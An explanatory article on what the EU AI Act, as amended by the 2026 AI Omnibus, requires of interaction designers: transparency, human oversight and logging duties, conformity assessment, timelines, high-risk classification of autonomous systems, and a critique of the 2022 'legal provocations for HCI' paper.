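# What the EU AI Act Requires of Interaction Designers of Autonomous Systems

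## What does the AI Act ask, and why does that concern designers?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is being phased in until August 2028. It binds anyone who sells AI systems in the Union, wherever they are based. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but kept its article numbers.

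Several of the Act's duties concern what people see, understand and can do while working with an AI system, so they fall to interaction designers as much as to lawyers and engineers. For this reason, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) called them "legal provocations" for human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computing systems and designs those systems to suit them.

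### A product-safety law with risk classes

Most regulators responded to the risks of AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU chose binding rules modelled on its product safety law, which already covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under such a law, the maker must meet a set of requirements before a product goes on sale, show that it has met them, attach the CE marking as a sign of compliance, and monitor the product afterwards. The AI Act follows the same scheme but also aims to protect fundamental rights, which its first article names alongside health and safety. The unfair rejection of a job applicant therefore counts as a harm, as a physical injury does.

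The Act's requirements depend on risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview divides into four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems come next and are subject to the strictest requirements short of a ban. Some systems outside that class, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency requirements, and the great majority have none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many products run.

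The Act can class a system as high-risk either because Annex III lists its use or because the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, for which other EU law requires an outside check. The Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a listed use. Breaches of most duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's reproduction of the consolidated text.

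### Provider, deployer and affected person

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks CVs, and an employer buys it to sort job applications. The firm is the provider, because it developed the system and markets it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes. The applicants are affected persons, because the tool ranks them although they never operate it. Article 3, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*), defines provider and deployer but not affected person, although Article 2 brings affected persons located in the Union within the Act's scope. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in Article 3, but the others, such as importers and distributors, seldom decide what an interface looks like.

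A designer would call the recruiter who works with the system its user, but the Act has no separate category for her. Her employer is the deployer, and she counts as one of its staff or as the overseer, the person the employer assigns to supervise the system. A provider can therefore give the employer complete instructions for use, the information it owes a deployer about the system's purpose and proper use, without the recruiter ever seeing them.

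The definition of intended purpose also helps set the limits of the design problem. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind for the system, including its context and conditions, as the provider states it in the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material. If a firm promises fully automatic shortlisting on its website, that promise helps define the intended purpose, even if the manual mentions human review.

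Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, the firm may intend the ranking as an aid to reading, but a recruiter short of time may open only the top ten CVs and reject the others unread. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of proper use. The provider must therefore work out what people will actually do with the tool, which is a large part of what HCI researchers study.

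Roles can also change under Article 25. Whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of Copilot, a general assistant that Microsoft forbids customers to use for filtering job applications. If someone in a company screens CVs with it anyway, the piece argues, the company has changed the purpose and may now be the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it. The piece quotes Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, who calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". For the designer of a general assistant, the on-screen description of its purpose is therefore legally significant, and so is what the tool readily does when a user ignores that description.

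### Regulation by design

In regulation by design, lawmakers prescribe properties that a product must have before anyone uses it, to make bad outcomes less likely. Much other law forbids an outcome and leaves the courts to deal with whoever causes it.

Designers in Europe know the approach from Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has required data protection by design and by default since 2018. The controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, must build data protection principles into its processing through technical and organisational measures, for example by leaving the date of birth off a sign-up form when the service has no use for it. It must also choose defaults that limit processing to the data each purpose needs, such as keeping an app's location sharing off until the user turns it on.

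The AI Act adopts the same idea. Articles 13, 14, 15 and 50 all require systems to be "designed and developed in such a way" as to bring about some result, and in three of the four the result is something that people can know or do. Article 25 GDPR binds the controller, which in the recruitment example will usually be the employer, and the GDPR merely encourages software makers to help. The AI Act, by contrast, puts the main design duties on the provider, who designs the screens. Neither law displaces the other, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act preserves EU data protection law for any personal data that the system handles, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

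The Act's purpose, as stated in Article 1, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Article 3 defines about seventy terms, but "trustworthy" is not among them. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the requirements for high-risk systems are built around that definition. The recitals of the AI Omnibus describe these requirements as responses to the risks of bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. In practice, then, a trustworthy system is one whose provider has identified the risks, reduced them to a level it can justify and kept the evidence.

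The Act regulates a system's risks and treats people's trust mostly as something that should follow. This is a narrower idea of trust than the one HCI researchers study. Recruiters may distrust a ranking tool that meets every requirement, or readily rely on a bad one because its interface makes the rankings look certain.

Three groups of duties reach the interface:

- Transparency: Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, while Article 50 requires, whatever the risk class, that people learn when they are dealing with an AI system or with certain kinds of AI-made content.
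- Human oversight: Article 14 requires that people can effectively supervise a high-risk system while it is in use, with the help of "appropriate human-machine interface tools".
- Documentation and logging: Article 11 requires a file that shows the authorities how a high-risk system meets the requirements, and Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it operates.

A better model alone satisfies none of these duties. The CV-ranking firm may estimate the uncertainty of each score very well, but if the screen shows only a list from 1 to 200, the recruiter has little help interpreting the output and no particular reason to overrule it. The logging duty involves interface design as well as back-end work, because someone has to decide whether the log will record that a recruiter opened a CV before rejecting it, and that decision depends on which actions the interface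 makes distinct.

### How a provider shows that it complies

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. For most listed uses, the provider carries it out alone. The CV-ranking firm checks its own tool against the requirements, completes the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and enters the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the documentation later, but nobody outside the firm has to review the ranking screen before release. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those for remote identification or emotion recognition, may currently need a check by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure set by that product's law, with the AI requirements added. A substantial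 modification after release requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A redesign that makes the control for overruling the system hard to find could plausibly qualify.

The requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The Commission described the procedure in reply to questions from the European Ombudsman. It begins with a formal request from the Commission to the European standards bodies. Those bodies draft the standard, the Commission reviews it, and if the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that the system complies unless they can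 show otherwise. Under the Commission's standardisation request, the presumption applies only to those requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider who takes another route has to show compliance without that presumption. Who writes these standards, and whether they should settle questions about fundamental rights at all, is in dispute.

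### The timetable, and why it slipped

The Act's parts take effect on different dates. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in the last two rows of this table and gave providers of generative AI systems already on sale four extra months to start marking synthetic content.

| Date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most rules on governance and penalties |
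| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark synthetic content, for generators on sale before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses (first planned for 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (first planned for 2 August 2027) |

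A designer of a chatbot therefore already works under binding law, while the designer of the CV-ranking tool has about a year left.

According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the rules because the standards, guidance, national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements were late. They reasoned that keeping the original date would have put the rules' effective application at risk and raised compliance costs more than could be justified. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

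CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act in July 2026. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 offers little guidance on interfaces because it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own work. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) places it under Article 17 of the Act. The other standards were still in development in late October, so designers had no harmonised standard to follow on transparency, oversight or logging. The new dates do not depend on the standards. The recitals only urge the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, so the duties will apply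 even if the drafts slip again.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the delay solved nothing. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to gain time. Whether the Act demands too much is open to argument, but her description of the changes is mostly accurate for the design duties. The AI Omnibus left the text of Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14 untouched, and in Article 11 it only extended a simplified form of documentation to somewhat larger companies. Anything that was vague about those duties in 2024 is just as vague now. Providers of high-risk systems got sixteen more months for listed uses and twelve for products.

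Some will gain much more because of the rule for systems already on sale. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Under the AI Omnibus's recitals, one lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A firm that sells its first CV-ranking licence to a private employer in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without oversight controls. Recital 177 of the AI Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so a redesign that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose can end the exemption. A firm that fears losing the exemption therefore has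 a reason not to redesign even a poor interface.

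## What are the "legal provocations", and have they held up?

Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree wrote *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) for designers, based on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They presented it at the NordiCHI conference in October 2022, almost two years before the Act entered into force. They use "legal provocation" to mean a legal requirement read as both a rule to obey and a prompt for new design work. They wanted HCI researchers to see that the proposal would legally require other people to practise parts of their craft.

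### From trust to risk management

Urquhart and colleagues start with the word "trustworthy". In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and similar principles influenced technical research on fairness, accountability and transparency. Urquhart and colleagues argue that the proposal treated trustworthiness more narrowly, as managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with fines for providers who fail to do so. On this view, trustworthiness is no longer a matter of personal or professional opinion. They expected this to affect "ethics washing", in which companies sign up to high-level principles to avoid regulation.

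This step has largely held up, although the adopted Act builds its requirements around risk without ever defining "trustworthy".

If trust comes from managing risk, then the duties that manage risk are where designers can contribute to it. The authors pick out five areas and name an opening for HCI in each:

- Data: Article 10 of the proposal required training and test data that suit the people and the setting the system is meant for. The authors see work here for human-data interaction, a strand of HCI that tries to put people at the centre of the flow of data, particularly in federated learning, where a model learns from data that stays on many separate devices.
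- Testing: Providers had to test for accuracy and for the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the authors take to include deliberate attacks. HCI researchers could write the scenarios for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail.
- Risk management: Usability evaluation can reveal risks before release, and fieldwork can reveal them afterwards. The authors cite a 2020 study by Emma Beede and colleagues of clinics that used AI to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Workflow, infrastructure and culture all affected how well the system detected it.
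- Documentation: A provider must be able to demonstrate compliance on demand. The authors propose system architectures that show how each feature corresponds to a legal requirement, as earlier research had tried for the GDPR.
- Human oversight: Providers had to build interface tools through which people can supervise the system. The authors point to intelligent user interfaces and to tools for collaborative decision-making, developed by studying the workplaces where people will use them.

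Some of these openings are stronger than others. The paper calls the role of human-data interaction in data governance under-explored, and concedes that documentation work may not seem obvious or attractive to HCI researchers. It emphasizes oversight most.

They also rely on a clause in Article 9 of the proposal that required providers to give "due consideration" to the user's knowledge, experience and training and to the environment of use. From this they conclude that the law mandates human-centred design methods, such as ethnography (extended observation of people at work) and prototyping together with users. HCI has suitable methods to offer, but the law does not require anyone to use them. A provider could plausibly give due consideration to recruiters by writing down some assumptions about them. Two years later the same three authors acknowledged in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of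 Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) that nothing in the regulation specifies how to do it.

### "Action not explanation is imperative"

The paper's central claim concerns how Articles 13 and 14 fit together. Article 13 of the proposal required that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Read alone, this seems to require explainable AI, the field that develops methods for showing why a model produced a given output. Urquhart and colleagues warn that technical researchers had misread EU law in this way before. Many took the GDPR to contain a "right to an explanation" of automated decisions and built techniques to satisfy it, while lawyers still disagreed about whether the right existed. The techniques also rarely reached ordinary users. They cite a 2020 study by Umang Bhatt and colleagues, which found that mostly engineers used the techniques, to debug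 and improve their own models.

The paper therefore interprets Article 13 in light of Article 14, which requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks. Overseers must, among other things, be able to interpret the system's output correctly, so transparency supports oversight, which in turn helps prevent harm. The paper argues that "Action not explanation is imperative": the interface must enable the overseer to act, and explanation has a subordinate role.

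For the CV-ranking tool, this would change the design team's starting point to how recruiters use a ranking during a working day. The team would then add explanations where they help someone decide whether to step in. A chart of the words that raised or lowered an applicant's score does little good if the recruiter cannot put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list.

The adopted wording partly supports this reading. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the human oversight measures, "including the technical measures" that help deployers interpret outputs (European Commission, *Article 13*). The Act therefore counts aids to interpretation as oversight measures, as the proposal already did. Article 14 again lists correct interpretation among the things the overseer must be able to do (European Commission, *Article 14*).

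However, Article 13 has purposes besides oversight. Its first paragraph requires enough transparency for deployers to use the system's output appropriately, including in ordinary work when nothing is going wrong. That transparency must also help providers and deployers meet their obligations, of which oversight is only one. In the proposal, another was the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how a system's use of personal data could affect people. Users had to draw on the Article 13 information for this assessment, and whoever writes it needs to understand the system but may never operate it. The paper's claim was therefore too strong even for the proposal.

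Lawmakers then added two items to the instructions for use. Where applicable, the instructions must now describe the system's capabilities for providing information "relevant to explain its output" and include information that enables deployers to interpret the output. Both items are listed under the system's characteristics, so Article 13 now briefly covers explanation separately from the oversight measures. The provision is weak because a provider whose system has no explanation feature can presumably treat the first item as not applicable.

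It is also doubtful whether action and understanding can be ranked. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, argue that people can oversee an AI system only to the extent that they perceive, understand and predict how it processes information. A recruiter who cannot tell a good ranking of candidates from a bad one does not know when to override it. The researchers share the earlier paper's doubts about explanations, citing research in which users became convinced of a system without understanding it, but conclude that designers must study understanding more closely. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise ranks neither above the other, defining oversight as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene.

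Article 14 lists five abilities. Three are mainly about knowing (understanding and monitoring the system, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting the output) and two are about acting (overriding the output, stopping the system). An interface would fail Article 14 if it explained everything but offered no way to intervene, or if it had excellent controls but unintelligible output. The paper's slogan covers only the first of these failures.

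The clearest evidence against the slogan is Article 86, which did not exist when the legal provocations were written. The European Commission's *Article 86* places this "right to explanation of individual decision-making" among the Act's remedies, far from the rules on oversight. Under the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people subject to certain significant decisions can obtain from the deployer an explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. A rejected job applicant does not oversee the system, so an explanation owed to her cannot be part of oversight.

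One possible reply is that this explanation also helps a different person act. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, says explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), the Austrian social ministry's manual for businesses, says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. This supports the general idea that an explanation should be useful to somebody. The legal claim is harder to defend, because Article 86 requires the deployer to give the explanation whether or not the applicant contests the decision.

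### How the adopted Act differs from the proposal

The table compares the passages on which the 2022 paper relied with their adopted counterparts.

| Point | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act | Effect on the 2022 paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What overseers must understand | "Fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations | Strengthens the focus on the task |
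| Who uses the system | "User" | "Deployer", defined in nearly the same words | Leaves open the gap the authors saw for private users |
| Stopping the system | A "stop" button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must halt "in a safe state" | Strengthens the focus on action |
| Recital on oversight | Recital 48: built-in limits, responsiveness to the operator, competent overseers | Recital 73: the same, plus guidance for overseers on intervening | Strengthens the link between information and action |
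| Rights of affected persons | None | Rights to complain and to an explanation | Overtakes the claim that citizens have no rights |

A duty to make people "fully understand" a system would have been hard to meet for any complex model and would have pushed providers towards ever more explanation. The adopted wording limits the duty to what is relevant. Article 14(3) now also requires oversight measures that are commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This brings the law closer to the position of the authors, who had insisted on context all along but in 2021 had to base that mainly on Article 9 and a recital.

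The change from "user" to "deployer" exposes a weakness in the paper's argument, although it looks like a minor tidying of terms and the paper had already reported that legal scholars were asking for it. The paper used "user" both for the organisation defined in the proposal and for the person at the screen, which made it easy to merge Article 13 with Article 14. In the adopted Act, Article 13 plainly requires transparency towards the employer, whereas Article 14 is about the people whom the employer assigns to oversight.

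The definition of "deployer" still excludes personal, non-professional use, so the original objection that the proposal provided for no oversight by consumers still stands. A patient who uses a high-risk medical device at home for her own purposes is not a deployer, and no one assigns her to oversee it.

Recital 48 said that oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. The paper chose to read this as a demand that interfaces respond to the competence people already have. That reading was generous, and *Recital 73* keeps the sentence without giving the reading more support. The recital's new material better supports the paper's argument that overseers should be given information so that they can act on it. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, summarises this material as calling,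 where appropriate, for mechanisms that guide and inform overseers so that they can decide whether, when and how to intervene. However, a recital only guides interpretation and imposes no duty of its own.

On citizens' rights, the paper said it was "not a matter of argument" that the proposal conferred none. That was a fair description of the proposal but is now out of date. In addition to the right in Article 86, Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority. The paper also cited legal scholar Lilian Edwards's argument that citizens have no say in whether a product reaches the market, which has held up better. Both new rights help people only once a system is on sale or in use, and for most listed uses the provider still assesses its own system before release.

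### Bringing the law to the people who design

The paper closes with two open problems. The first is how legal duties can reach the people who make design decisions. The paper observes that ethical and technical agendas dominated AI development and that legal requirements had no obvious way into the process. It suggests that HCI researchers work with legal scholars.

Their own project made a start with a legal support system for the design of AI vehicles. *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation*, Design Informatics' page for the British research programme that ran from November 2020 to April 2023, lists the system among its outputs. The system is based on formal argumentation and an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts and their relations. Ordinary product teams are far from using research tools of this kind.

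Official guidance comes closer. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from the Spanish agency that supervises AI, offers practical recommendations for use until the harmonised standards arrive. It directs readers to a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight together. This grouping fits the paper's argument that transparency and oversight belong together, though it does not put one above the other. Designers will probably meet these duties mainly through such a standard, and while it remains a draft, the first problem the paper raises is only partly solved.

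No published reply seems to address the "action" reading directly. The closest independent work is by Calero Valdez and colleagues, who also put HCI at the centre of the Act but are more worried about what happens if the field doesn't get involved. They cite the cookie banner as a warning. The GDPR was meant to give people control over their data, but its most visible result was a pop-up that people mostly ignore and that some companies design to steer them towards consent. The group fears that the AI Act will similarly lead to pro forma certificates and explanations that are really meant to persuade.

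This group wants HCI to develop methods reliable enough for certification, so that someone could demonstrate that a particular interface satisfies the mandate for human control. This is more demanding than what Urquhart and colleagues offer, which is a list of opportunities for design work, and more useful to a provider facing a conformity assessment.

### Can a system comply and still not be trustworthy?

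The second problem the paper raises is whether meeting the requirements produces a trustworthy system. The paper describes the requirements as "basically good engineering practices" and argues that they have little to do with fundamental rights. A provider could spend heavily on compliance and still build a system that violates those rights.

This is hard to reconcile with their starting point, because if the law defines trustworthiness, a compliant system ought to be trustworthy by definition. The two claims are compatible only if one separates the law's aim of keeping risks to people's rights acceptable from the steps it prescribes, which may miss some of those risks. The proposal acknowledged a similar limit in a recital, which stated that classing a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation. An employer could break equality law with a CV-ranking tool whose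 scores are clear, whose log is complete and whose override button works. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) have since examined the related question of how human oversight and fairness are connected under the Act.

Crabtree and two colleagues pursued their own doubt in a 2024 paper on the "epistopics" of risk. They held about five hours of open-ended conversation with five practitioners: three staff members of a medical device manufacturer, a cyber-security expert who worked on machine learning in vehicles, and a policy expert from the UK's medical device regulator. The sociologist Mike Lynch coined "epistopics" for recurring topics of knowledge, such as measurement or proof, that take a different form in each workplace. Crabtree and colleagues use the word for risks that practitioners know from their daily work and that general frameworks leave out. They call these risks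 "iterable" because other researchers can look for them elsewhere.

Two of the manufacturer's stories are directly relevant to interfaces. In one, health services in England used the company's automated screening within a chain of human graders, and the same system led to different error rates depending on where in the chain it was placed. In the other, the company had built a classifier that could return "I don't know" and pass an image to a person. It handled about 90% of the images and left the rest to the customer. This is close to a textbook design for human oversight, but some customers disliked having to deal with one image in ten. According to the research director, sparing them that work meant accepting errors, perhaps one in a hundred.

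Crabtree and colleagues conclude from such accounts that a system may, at least in theory, comply fully and still perform badly because of how a customer has arranged the work around it. They add that the Act's post-market monitoring checks for compliance and so may miss the cause. They also repeat the 2022 reading of Article 14, that it goes beyond explainable AI and requires tools for intervening. The interviews do not test that reading, and if anything the "I don't know" story complicates it, since the customers had the means to act and would have preferred not to need them.

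*Responsibility and Regulation* (McGarry, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024), a short paper on trust in medical AI, draws on four hour-long interviews with four people, one from a regulator and three from a device manufacturer. McGarry and colleagues found that acceptable accuracy depends on where the system sits in the workflow and on the consequences of each kind of error. With a slowly progressing disease, a missed case may be caught at the next annual visit, while a false alarm sends a healthy patient to a specialist. They therefore question whether accuracy alone can measure trustworthiness.

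The two 2024 papers are not independent evidence. Several remarks appear in both in almost the same words, so the papers evidently draw on largely the same conversations. The participants were partners in the research project, many other partners refused to go on the record, and the manufacturer had to approve what the researchers reported. The researchers answer that qualitative work depends on insight, not numbers. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such risks exist, but it does not show how common they are.

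McGarry and colleagues also see a possible contradiction in how the Act treats systems that keep learning after release. They read Article 43 as never counting such learning as a substantial modification, although Article 3 would count any change that affects compliance. The contradiction mostly disappears because Article 43 exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the original assessment. Crabtree and colleagues describe the rule correctly and raise a better objection. Security patches, model updates and usability improvements may each be too small to count as substantial, yet together they can amount to a different system, and it is unclear how a plan for predetermined changes would prevent that.

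## Which autonomous systems fall under the design duties?

The duties on oversight, interpretable output and logging apply only to high-risk systems, and autonomy does not determine whether a system is high-risk. The Act has no category called "autonomous system". Article 3 defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A robot vacuum cleaner that moves around a flat unattended will usually fall outside the high-risk rules, while a program that ranks CVs for a recruiter to review must meet all of them. Autonomy does affect how a high-risk system is overseen, because Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with it.

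Classification depends on what the system is for or on the kind of product it belongs to. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May in three parts covering general principles, regulated products and listed uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft also predates the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and is out of date on machinery.

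### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) covers regulated products and sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure may endanger them, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only fits the heating schedule to the household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause no more than a cold room or a higher bill.

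In July the European Parliament and Council wrote a similar distinction into the Act. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)). A design team that wants to argue that its system only assists the user therefore also has to work out what happens when the assistance is wrong.

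Whether a product meets the condition about outside assessment depends on what kind of product it is. Some product laws let a maker skip the outside body by following harmonised standards, but in the Commission's view the AI is high-risk even then. An assessment required only because of risks such as radio interference does not meet the condition.

Article 6(2) covers only the specific uses that Annex III lists within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

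A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person make the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status.

### The exemption, and a test for designers

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it is intended for one of four kinds of task:

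- A narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into text or finding duplicates.
- Improving the result of finished human work, such as flagging contradictions in it.
- Comparing finished human decisions with earlier patterns, such as spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading. The output must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- Preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

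The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, documents the reasoning and registers the system in the EU database. Authorities can overrule that judgment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

The European Commission wants the four conditions read narrowly, and its examples show that an exemption can depend on the interface. In one example, a system scans visa files, sorts the documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It can be exempt as long as it does not hide or rank documents by merit, label any of them "useful" or "less useful", or suggest next steps. If a designer later adds a "most relevant first" view, the change may look cosmetic, but the system could lose its exemption.

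Human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but adding a review step to a scoring tool does not make the scoring preparatory.

A designer could work through these questions in order:

1. Is the AI itself a regulated product, or could someone get hurt if it failed inside one? If so, and if the product law requires an outside assessment, it is high-risk.
2. Does anything the provider writes or shows about the system include a use listed in Annex III? If not, the second route is probably closed, although general-purpose systems are a difficult case.
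3. Does the system evaluate a person? If it does, and the use is listed, no exemption is available.
4. Does the output carry a judgement about the case, such as a score, a ranking, a filter or a recommendation? If so, an exemption is unlikely.

A system with a listed use that passes the last two questions may qualify, but the provider must still name the condition it relies on.

### When high-risk status does not bring the design duties

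The Act classifies AI in some products as high-risk but leaves the requirements to other laws. Articles 8 to 15 apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which include toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B includes the laws on cars, aircraft and trains. Under Article 2(2), little of the Act applies to AI that is high-risk because of a Section B product, beyond the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and some final provisions. Articles 13 and 14 do not bind the makers of this AI. The content of those articles will apply to these products only when the Commission writes it into the sector's own rules.

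The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026 to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, along with its articles on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The additions will be "health and safety requirements", so it is uncertain how far they will cover the fundamental rights that the Act protects.

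Civil aviation was already in Section B. Lawmakers amended seven more articles of the aviation regulation so that when the Commission makes rules about AI safety components under those articles, it must take Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act into account. The recitals describe this as a technical correction. The change is weaker than the one for machinery because it has no deadline and "taken into account" leaves more room to depart from the AI Act.

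Neither amendment mentions Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight. A machine could therefore have well-designed oversight controls that the AI Act requires nobody in the factory to use, although workplace safety laws may require it.

### What applies to particular systems

| System | High-risk? | Where the design duties come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless car | Yes, because of its driving functions | Vehicle law |
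| Drone | If its failure could hurt someone and product law requires an outside assessment | Mainly aviation law |
| Collaborative factory robot | If the AI prevents injuries or could cause them, and the machine is of a kind that needs an outside assessment | Machinery Regulation |
| Surgical or diagnostic system | If medical device law requires an outside assessment | AI Act, together with medical device law |
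| Home robot | Usually not, unless it endangers people or reads emotions from voice or face | Depends on the route |
| Water pressure system | If it protects the network of a designated critical operator | AI Act |
| Hiring tool | If it filters or evaluates applicants | AI Act |
| General-purpose agent | Depends on how the provider presents it | AI Act, though on whom is disputed |

**Cars.** The European Commission gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component. A provider may sell it as a comfort feature, but it can cause a collision if it steers unexpectedly. A system that does all the driving is an even clearer case, although vehicle law governs what its passengers or remote operators must be able to see and stop. A drowsiness monitor is less obvious. The Commission places it outside the listed use of emotion recognition because fatigue is a physical state. But the monitor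 in the Commission's example can also take control and stop the car, which would seem to make it a safety component by the product route.

The rules for road infrastructure can be stricter than those for an autonomous car. AI that adjusts traffic lights to traffic conditions is a listed high-risk use when an operator designated as critical runs it, so Articles 13 and 14 apply to it directly.

**Drones.** The same drone can carry AI systems in different classes. The Commission treats AI that decides where to spray chemicals on a field as a safety component, because it could fail to account for people nearby. AI that forecasts the harvest normally is not a safety component. Whether the maker has to treat the sprayer as an aircraft or as machinery, the law that applies is now in Section B. The design duties still apply to a drone that identifies people by matching their faces against a database,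 because remote biometric identification is a listed use and Article 2(2) does not remove the duties for listed uses. Some police uses of remote biometric identification are banned.

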